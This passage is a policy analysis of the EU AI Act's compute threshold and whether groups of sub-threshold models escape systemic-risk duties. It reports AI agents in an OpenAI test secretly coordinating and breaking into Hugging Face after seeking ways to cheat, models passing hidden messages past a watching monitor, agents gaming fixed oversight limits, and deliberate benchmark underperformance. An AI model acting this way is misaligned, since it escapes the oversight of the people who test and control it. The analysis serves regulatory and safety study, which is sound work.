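The criterion on autonomy and tools might offer a way round this. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the AI Office says that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" in its designation. The planner uses the other four models as tools, sending them requests and receiving answers much as it would with a search engine or a calculator. The Commission could therefore argue that the planner's capabilities include everything it can do with the other four,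 and designate the planner.

This argument has some merit. In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers who contest their classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use, so it already accepts that tools affect capability. Accepting the argument would also be useful, because the planner's provider would have to assess the model in the systems where people are likely to use it.

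But the argument may cover too many models, because almost any competent model can pass a request to a stronger one. If the stronger model's abilities counted as its own, a weak chatbot connected to a leading model would be equivalent to that leading model. The Commission would need a way to separate the planner's own abilities from those of the models it calls, and the published guidance does not offer one. The most advanced models also use tools, so the planner with its four helpers should arguably have to match a leading model equipped with tools.

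Reach is a simpler basis than capability when all five models are in one popular product. Everyone who uses the product uses the models inside it, so the Commission could cite the same user figures in five separate decisions. But a provider could object that reach alone fits poorly with the Act's definition of systemic risk, and reach would not help with a highly capable combination that has few users.

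The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025. Its guidelines give ten examples of what is and isn't a general-purpose model, but the passage on designation contains none, so providers cannot tell from it how the Commission would treat a group of models. They would learn more from a decision on a real case, and the designated model should then appear on the Commission's public list.

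### What the AI Office says about agents

Systems like the one in the example resemble what companies now sell as agents. The European Commission's answer on agents notes that some people use "agentic AI" for configurations that combine several agents. The Commission considers the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "sufficient to cover AI agents" and does not treat agents as a separate legal category. An agent typically combines at least one general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

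That is correct but incomplete. The wording "at least" allows for an agent with several models, but the rest of the answer discusses the autonomy and tool use of "the model" and refers to the parts of the code on a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use. It does not mention the case of several models that share the work and are each below the threshold. Both sets of rules would apply in that case too, but neither would require anyone to assess systemic risk.

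Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put more weight on the rules for systems. She said in April 2026 that agents come mainly under the rules for general-purpose AI systems and the transparency rules for generative AI, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026). The Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. This definition fits agents naturally, but the Act's duties on systemic risk are not among the rules for systems.

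Official statements on enforcement again focus on models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a notice on the powers that the AI Office gained in August 2026, states that the rules for general-purpose models cover models used in agents. It lists the risks that providers in the upper tier must address, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control, and mentions public concern about AI acting outside human control. These duties address that concern well when the agent contains a large model.

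The AI Office calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Its call for tenders for technical help includes a separate lot for evaluating the safety and security of agents. An evaluation method designed for agents would test the whole system, so it could show what a group of small models can do, but it would not by itself oblige a provider to run the test.

### What the rules for systems add

The Act's rules for AI systems apply to the finished product, regardless of how many models it contains or how much compute went into them. In that respect, these rules suit multi-model systems better than Chapter V does.

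Some rules already apply to the five-model system. Its provider may not sell it for a banned practice such as social scoring. According to the European Commission, the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may also require safeguards in an agent's design. Since August 2026, the provider has also had to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system and that others can recognise the text and images it generates as artificial.

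The rules for high-risk systems require much more. Before selling such a system, the provider has to set up risk management, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The provider of the five-model system would have to test the models together, because the requirements apply to the performance of the whole system. It would be responsible for a fault in how the planner passes work to the coding model, even if each model worked perfectly by itself.

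But capability alone does not make a system high-risk. For most products, the provider has to check a list of specific uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission stresses that a system must match one of the listed uses, not just operate in the same area. If a company sells the five models as a tool for sorting job applications, the whole tool is high-risk, but if it sells them as a general assistant for programmers, the tool is probably not high-risk, even if it is unusually good at breaking into other people's computers.

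General-purpose systems are a partial exception. If someone uses one for a high-risk purpose or builds it into a high-risk product, its provider should cooperate with the provider of that product to help it meet its own duties for that use. This does not require a general assessment of what the system could do if misused.

The high-risk rules have also been delayed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because recruitment is a listed use, even the five-model recruitment tool does not have to meet them until December 2027.

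### The AI Office's power over a company's own systems

National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus widens an exception to this division. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for a system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking, developed the model and the system. The exception now applies even when one subsidiary trains the models and another sells the product.

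In the first version of the example, a single authority, the AI Office, supervises the five models and the system that contains them. The European Parliament and Council allow it to order a company to give access to its system, explain the system and keep documents. The Office may also enter the company's premises in the Union and question its staff. A company that does not comply may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

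Exceptions apply where another authority already has special responsibility, such as for AI used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. Systems provided by the police, border authorities and financial institutions can also stay with their existing supervisors.

When five different companies supply the models, or when the builder uses openly released ones, a national authority still supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the suppliers, so neither is responsible for both. The two are supposed to cooperate, but the AI Office would start with information about individual models, and the national authority would start with a product that may not fall under any of the stricter rules.

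The text is unclear about what happens when a company combines its own models with other providers' models. The new rule covers systems based on general-purpose "models" where "the model" and the system come from the same provider. If a company trained the planner and bought in the other four models, the condition could be read as met for the planner or as not met for most of the system. The change was meant to make supervision more coherent for systems linked to the AI Office's work on models, which favours the first reading. A national authority might prefer the second, because under the first the AI Office would have exclusive responsibility and the authority would lose its own.

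In either case, the new power lets the AI Office enforce existing duties but adds none on systemic risk. The Office can inspect the five-model system to see whether it meets the transparency rules or uses a banned practice, but it cannot fine the company for skipping a systemic-risk assessment, because the Act does not require one for this system.

The most useful effect may be indirect. If an inspection of the whole system showed that the planner was far more capable than expected from its compute, the AI Office could apparently use that finding to argue for designating it. The Omnibus restricts the use of information collected this way to the purposes of the AI Act, and designating a model is one of them. The AI Office would still need a legitimate reason for the inspection, since a request for information has to state its legal basis and purpose.

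### Would anyone stay below the threshold on purpose?

Developers have some reason to keep a model below the threshold, because adversarial testing and security cost money. But that is not evidence that a particular company acted on this reason.

A low total proves little, because developers have ordinary reasons to use less compute. Chips are expensive and hard for some companies to get, and small models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3, at a third of the threshold, and GLM-5, at two-thirds, are about what one would expect from companies trying to get good results from limited hardware. A company may also use several small models because a large one costs too much for simple requests, whether or not the Act applies to it.

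Tax researchers look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report an income just below the point where a higher rate begins. The same test would be difficult to apply to training compute, because many developers do not publish theirs and outside estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of about two on average. Such estimates would spread a cluster of models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP between roughly 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, so the cluster would hardly be visible. A multi-model system would be even harder to detect, because none of its models has to be near the threshold.

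Planning documents would be better evidence. The European Commission expects providers to record the assumptions behind their advance estimates of compute. If a company planned one large model, then replaced it with several smaller ones after its lawyers read the estimate, those records might show the change. The AI Office has been able to request them since August 2026.

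## Can a group of models be dangerous when none of its members is?

Nobody has to assess a group of sub-threshold models for systemic risk, but this only matters if such a group could do serious harm. Several researchers think that groups of models could, and that testers who examine models one at a time would miss it. Applied to the Act's threshold, their argument needs four things to be true:

- Developers and regulators mostly test models separately.
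- Models increasingly work with other models, including those of other companies.
- A group can have abilities or tendencies that none of its members shows alone.
- Some of these are dangerous even when every member is below the threshold.

There is reasonable evidence for most of this, but very little about groups made up entirely of sub-threshold models.

### Testing models one at a time

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation", even though the systems will soon have to interact. This is no longer quite true in the EU. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that the code of practice lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that providers in the upper tier should test for.

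Nugteren objects that such a test measures the tendencies of one model and cannot detect behaviour that exists only when models interact. This objection is a little too strong for copies of the same model, which a provider can run together and observe. It holds for models from different companies, because no provider knows every model its own will interact with. Thirty models can form 435 pairs and 142,506 groups of five, so a tester would have to guess which combinations matter.

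Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare in early 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues. They are probably more common now. Nugteren writes that many AI products already pass parts of a task to smaller models without the user seeing it. Shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, make it easier to connect agents from different companies.

Even agents that serve their users perfectly can cause trouble together, because their users want different things. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One assistant like this is a nuisance, but if everybody had one, the restaurants would be fully booked even though half their tables were empty. Research that Nugteren cites found that individually safe models can be combined to produce harmful outputs that each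 model rarely produces alone.

Finding the cause afterwards is difficult too. In a 2025 experiment that Nugteren describes, the best AI system identified the agent responsible for a team's failure in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to review the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. They had the complete logs, whereas companies whose models work together would each have only their own.

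### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three types, according to what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to drive. One learned the American rule of moving to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian rule of moving to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%) before this training and in 31 of 40 (77.5%) after it.

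The models predictably got in each other's way, because the experimenters had taught them incompatible rules. But each did what it had learned, and a test of either one against its own country's rules would have found nothing wrong. GPT-3.5 was probably below the threshold, but a version of GPT-4, which was above it, described the scenes to both drivers.

**Conflict** happens when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. An example is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, in which agents fish in a shared lake, graze animals on a common pasture or decide how much to pollute. Of the 15 language models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. In such situations, when one agent starts to take too much, the others often take more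 as well. The less advanced models presumably did no better, so a rule that singles out the most capable models would be a poor way to find this problem.

**Collusion** is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, usually because it comes at their expense. In 2017, German petrol stations began to make wide use of adaptive pricing algorithms, which set prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. They could do this without exchanging messages because each had data on how the other responded to a price change.

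Pricing algorithms and the trading programs behind the Flash Crash of 2010 are much simpler than language models, and Chapter V covers neither. Nugteren recounts how, in the crash, a single sell order set off a chain reaction among the trading programs that briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned.

These cases are good evidence that a group can do harm even when none of its members is dangerous. But the harm came from speed, numbers and incentives, and had little to do with advanced capability. A cartel of simple pricing programs could therefore cost drivers a lot of money without posing a systemic risk in the Act's sense. Nugteren suggests that competition law may be a better tool for such cases.

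Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing goals that other people don't share. In one experiment they describe, models tried to pass hidden messages to each other while another model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Mixtral is almost certainly far below the threshold, but it was not very far behind GPT-4, the largest model.

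### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make the bolder claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, and define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes instead that some company will build AGI as a single model.

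In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent plans the work and assigns another to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends, and the planner then writes the summary.

The example is too weak to support the hypothesis. The agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single leading model with a search engine, a document reader and the ability to run code could do the same work. Tomašev and colleagues set a much stricter standard for AGI itself, under which the network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve, across a wide enough range of subjects. Nobody seems to have shown a group of models below the threshold doing anything close to this.

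They also give an economic reason to expect such networks. A leading model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper, specialized models that are good enough, and somebody then has to connect them. This explains well why the networks would grow, but it is less convincing as a reason why they would become generally intelligent before a single model does, because customers with very hard tasks may pay for the leading model.

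Single models have also improved quickly since the paper came out. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR, a research organisation, uses the same human timescale to measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, and has since put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

"Sub-AGI" is a much wider category than "below the AI Act's compute threshold". Tomašev and colleagues did not consider any existing model close to AGI, including those trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so a patchwork of five frontier models would fit their hypothesis. The hypothesis could therefore be right even if groups of sub-threshold models never became dangerous.

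A patchwork AGI might be hard to recognise, because there would be no single model to test and perhaps no clear point at which the network became an AGI. The network might gain skills gradually, or improve suddenly when someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks. People might also be part of it, doing narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the goals.

### Safeguards for a network of agents

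Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, on the assumption that any one of them could fail.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Control how agents deal with each other | Monitored connections to the outside world, automatic halts, deposits that an agent loses if it behaves badly |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Certified resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop each agent |
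| Monitoring and oversight | Notice new group behaviour | Tracking which agents work together, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Liability for harm by groups, insurance, international standards |

The agents would trade services in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, and every agent would have an identity tied to its legal owner. Fees would discourage behaviour that harms everyone. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay more than one that added something new. If the number of transactions jumped, the market could slow down or stop automatically.

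The monitoring layer deals most directly with the danger that testing each agent separately would miss. Overseers would map which agents exchange work and look for clusters that become stable and closely connected, especially if their problem-solving ability jumps at the same time. Agents might learn to stay just below a known fixed limit, so some triggers would be secret. Secret triggers could work for an alarm inside a market, but a law has to tell companies when their duties begin.

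The weak point is the market's isolation from the outside world. The agents are useful only if they can affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so can also let harm out. Safe agents may also lose customers to cheaper ones that skip the checks, so Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that would let an agent charge more. They admit that many of the measures still need to be developed and that the proposal is for a future, large-scale network, not today's agents.

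Detection seems especially far off. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of agents, takes the patchwork hypothesis seriously but concedes that its design could not detect a patchwork AGI. The design monitors individual agents and unusual exchanges between pairs but does not analyse the network as a whole, so it could miss hundreds of exchanges that each look ordinary but together add up to something new.

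Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage in networks, because visible exchanges between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden workings of one very capable model. This is a fair point, but it holds only if the agents use channels that overseers know about and can read.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to test each agent separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

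The agents divided up the work, and one gave out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. This is unusually direct evidence that agents can achieve more, and behave differently, when they find each other.

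It does not show that sub-threshold models are dangerous in groups, because these agents ran on frontier models. OpenAI says an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol" was mainly responsible. The other agents used Sol itself, which the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes as OpenAI's "new flagship model". OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but both were almost certainly well above 10^25 FLOP. The agents weren't harmless individually either, since many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the others.

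Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, presented the incident as a real example of the systemic risk the Act was designed to address. A rule aimed at the largest models fits the incident fairly well, though the internal model may have been outside the Act at the time because OpenAI had not released it.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives". An attacker could build such a collective from open-weight models without a company monitoring its use, so the danger depends partly on how capable those models are.

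### How far other models trail the leaders

The largest models remain ahead on the hardest tasks, which is the main reason to keep watching them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

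The gap depended on the length of the task. On 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models at hacking even when it was new.

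Long attacks require planning, so these results could mean that a group of weaker models would need a large one to plan for it. But AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. A specialist model might supply a missing skill, but adding specialists would help much less if the problem was planning. AISI also has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats this comparison as weaker evidence.

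The results are an imperfect guide to models below the threshold, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro may have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. AISI doesn't give their training compute. If they are above the threshold, models below it are probably further behind than four to seven months. On the other hand, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. The results also cover only cyber tasks, and the gap could be quite different in biology or persuasion.

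Newer closed models may have widened the gap. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 suggests a more modest gap, though it comes from different tests.

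It is less certain that a group needs its large model specifically for planning. In the web research experiments by Kim and colleagues, strong searchers mattered more than a strong coordinator, but those teams still included a strong model. If a dangerous group needs one too, that model's provider will usually have systemic-risk duties.

But weaker models are much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help only if the model didn't always stall at the same step.

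## How could the rule be repaired or replaced?

A better rule than the 10^25 threshold would track models' capabilities more closely, cover capability that comes from several models working together, and still be possible to apply before the product's release. No one seems to have proposed a rule that does all three. Existing proposals would change the threshold, score a model's capability, count its users, or move the duties from the model to its developer or to the finished system.

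### Moving the number

A provider can estimate training compute before training starts, wherever the threshold is set. Erben and colleagues estimate that a few weeks before the main training run, when the provider commits the chips, it can be confident that its model will cross the threshold. There is no model to test at that point, so the AI Office learns from the notification that a large model is coming, but not much about how dangerous it will be.

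A study for the Joint Research Centre recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because the regulator can examine only a limited number of models. It projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and the uncertainty ranged from 25 models to 2,007, which is too wide for any office to plan its staffing. Enforcing even the lighter duties takes up the AI Office's time. In August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

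A threshold of 10^26 would leave out GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, which are now years behind the leading models. But it would soon need raising again. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to single out.

One way to keep the threshold current is to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest is still Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's median projection is that 11 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest in 2030, so this rule would probably cover about as many models as intended. But one company's training run would change every other developer's duties. A developer could also raise the threshold by announcing a huge run, or hold it down by not disclosing one.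 Tying the threshold to the general trend in large runs instead would make this harder.

The other way is for people to reset the threshold regularly. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their summary, but later in the study they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster to a sudden breakthrough. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a threshold that has to last six months must start twice as high as it would if it were based on current models alone. Companies need some warning because a training run takes two to six months, so Erben and colleagues suggest publishing non-binding ranges for future thresholds.

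Changing the compute threshold twice a year would be difficult under the Act's procedure. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act making such a change, and they can extend this by another three months, so one change could still be pending when the next review begins.

A higher threshold also misses models that match the dangerous abilities of last year's models with much less compute. GLM-5 could have used 14 times as much compute and still stayed below 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept this limitation. As abilities spread to smaller models, they would use other regulatory tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models that nobody worries about. The Act's other tool for covering capable smaller models is designation.

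They also describe a case in which no compute threshold would work. If developers stopped training new base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that used little compute, capability could rise a lot while total compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

### Who wants a different number

In January 2025 France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria for systemic risk before the duties began to apply that August, as Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025). By July both France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025).

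Some support for a change came from people who were not seeking lighter rules. Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to write the safety chapter of the code of practice, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider contest the presumption, so the experts probably meant an easier procedure.

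*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP "in the near term". It also objects to counting the original model's compute when another company modifies the model, because a small firm that made a trivial change to a model just below the threshold could then take on all the duties that apply above it. The firm might skip a safety improvement to avoid this. The Commission's final guidelines use the one-third rule instead, which spares the small firm but leaves the gap just below the threshold.

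The paper calls capability evaluations the best measure, but proposes them as an optional alternative to compute because benchmarks are not yet reliable enough to give companies legal certainty. If "optional" meant that providers could choose their own test, those that build capable models with little compute would choose the compute test, while those that use a lot of compute for weaker models would choose benchmarks. Only models above both thresholds would remain in the upper tier.

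The Commission planned to brief member states on the update in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities. The note marked the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether this meant a delay beyond 2026. The Commission apparently intended to revisit the threshold before working on a better test.

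In April the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, Bertuzzi reported. The amending law of July 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. It did not change the threshold either. In late November the scientific panel discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold, and the Commission does not seem to have announced a decision.

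### Scoring capability

The most direct repair would be to measure high-impact capabilities, which are the Act's stated concern. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), also written for the Joint Research Centre, sets out a way to do this. It combines the results of several benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's.

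The regulator starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how widely their scores vary, so the regulator converts each score into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the benchmark's average. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these converted scores that differs most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum works as a rough measure of general capability.

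The example in the study covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a set of very hard questions called GPQA-diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics test, and HumanEval, which tests programming. If A, B, C and D are a model's results on these four tests, in that order and written as fractions, the formula is:

score = 2.60A + 3.27B + 2.30C + 1.98D − 5.25

GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, got 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% on the four tests:

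2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.98

With unrounded weights, the result is 0.99, and any model that scores 0.99 or higher would count as having high-impact capabilities. The table compares this test with the compute threshold for five models.

| Model | Training compute, share of 10^25 | Capability score | Upper tier by compute? | Upper tier by score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
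| Llama 3.1 405B | 380% | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 360% | 1.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 160% | 0.49 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 1.83 | No | Yes |

The two tests give different results for four of the five models. The score is the better guide under the law's own definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But the result depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, and by July 2025 they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. If the reference were o1-preview, which scored 2.79, none of the five would be in the upper tier. The Commission would have to justify its choice of reference model, as it now has to justify the 10^25 threshold.

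The scores can also be unreliable. In the example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got −2.66, well below the far weaker Llama 2 7B, because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. The same table gives Llama 2 7B 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview, which is almost certainly wrong. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the numbers as a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors do not discredit the method, but they show how much a classification could depend on a setting such as the maximum answer length.

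The ranking is otherwise fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, only about 4% of model pairs changed order. But a single score loses information. In the example, it captured 69% of the variation in results, and a model that was average overall but exceptional at one dangerous subject could look harmless.

A benchmark stops being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and would update the set of benchmarks every six months. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. Their set probably needs replacing by now. Each replacement also changes the weights and the threshold, so a provider couldn't compare its new score with last year's.

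**Deliberate underperformance.** A provider could train its model to do badly on the chosen tests, or run the tests in a way that hides what the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, prescribe exactly how to run each test, and let the regulator's result replace the provider's if it was substantially better. They also expect reputation to help, since customers look at the same benchmarks. Concern for reputation should work for a company that sells its model as the best available, but less well for one that competes on price or builds the model only for its own product.

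**Cost and timing.** Hobbhahn and colleagues test in stages, which largely avoids running expensive evaluations on every new model. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most providers run anyway, needs no further tests. They consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days, and would then use only part of it. But testing has to wait until the model is trained. The score can be ready before release, but unlike compute, it can't be used to make the provider secure the model during training.

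The first stage could also miss a specialized model. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, points out that a model can be behind the frontier in general and still be useful for a cyber or nuclear attack. He would therefore add benchmarks that test directly for particular harms as a second way for a model to enter the upper tier. To limit costs, providers would run the expensive benchmarks only on models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This would still miss a general model that is below the threshold but good at a dangerous subject, unless its provider advertised it for that field.

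The tests for harm are also less mature than the general ones. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover very narrow problems. Many also include questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity has fairly good benchmarks, but tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage. Fixed questions can't cover every way of misusing a model, so he would still have human experts try to break it.

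### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes a trigger based on reach, defined as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Providers above a certain size would report how many people use the model through its own interface or through other companies' software.

The argument for considering reach is that some harms depend on how many people use a model rather than on how advanced it is. If a model two years behind the leaders had 50 million users and gave one in a thousand of them harmful medical advice, 50,000 people would receive it. Regulators relying on a compute threshold or a capability score would have no reason to examine this model.

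A model's reach, or how widely it is used, doesn't measure what it can do, so a rule based on reach alone would be a poor substitute for the present one. A powerful hacking model with 200 customers would escape it. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues propose using reach alongside compute and capability, which answers this objection well.

Timing is harder to fix, because a new model has no users before release. An established company can forecast its user numbers reasonably well, since a new version of its chatbot will usually take over the old version's audience. A newcomer has no earlier audience to base a forecast on, as would have been the case for ChatGPT in 2022. Users of open models are also hard to count, because a developer may know how often people have downloaded its model but can't see how many people use each copy.

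### Regulating the developer

A law could also place duties on companies instead of individual models. A company that spends billions on AI research probably understands the risks of its models better than anyone else. Splitting its work among several models would not change its duties. The rule could apply before a model exists and cover models used only internally. That would help with cases like the Hugging Face incident, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model that may have been outside the AI Act.

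California's SB 53 bases companies' duties on revenue as well as training compute. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it.

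The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used spending instead of revenue. It covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The EU's counting rules don't link teacher and student models in this way. Later amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law.

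Both laws still apply only to companies that train a model with a large amount of compute, and the revenue test then excludes the smaller companies from that group. A company that trained fifty models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would be outside California's law whatever its revenue, even though the total would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the law no longer tested for a large model, it would have to rely on company size alone, which is a crude measure. A revenue threshold would put the oil company Aramco in the top tier despite its unremarkable Metabrain model, and would leave out a well-funded laboratory that had not sold anything yet. A threshold based on AI research spending would work better in both cases, but it is harder to check because companies can divide salaries, chips and cloud bills between AI and other work in many ways.

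Total compute across all of a developer's models may be the best of the three. It would include failed experiments, which the EU's rules leave out of a model's total for good reason, but which are relevant to a company-wide measure because they show how much research the company can do.

None of these measures would cover a small, efficient developer. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, far less than New York's original spending limit. The usual reply, that the most dangerous new abilities will appear first at the richest companies, is probably true. But it is also the argument for a high compute threshold, and in both cases it doesn't address the companies that develop those abilities later.

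### Regulating the system

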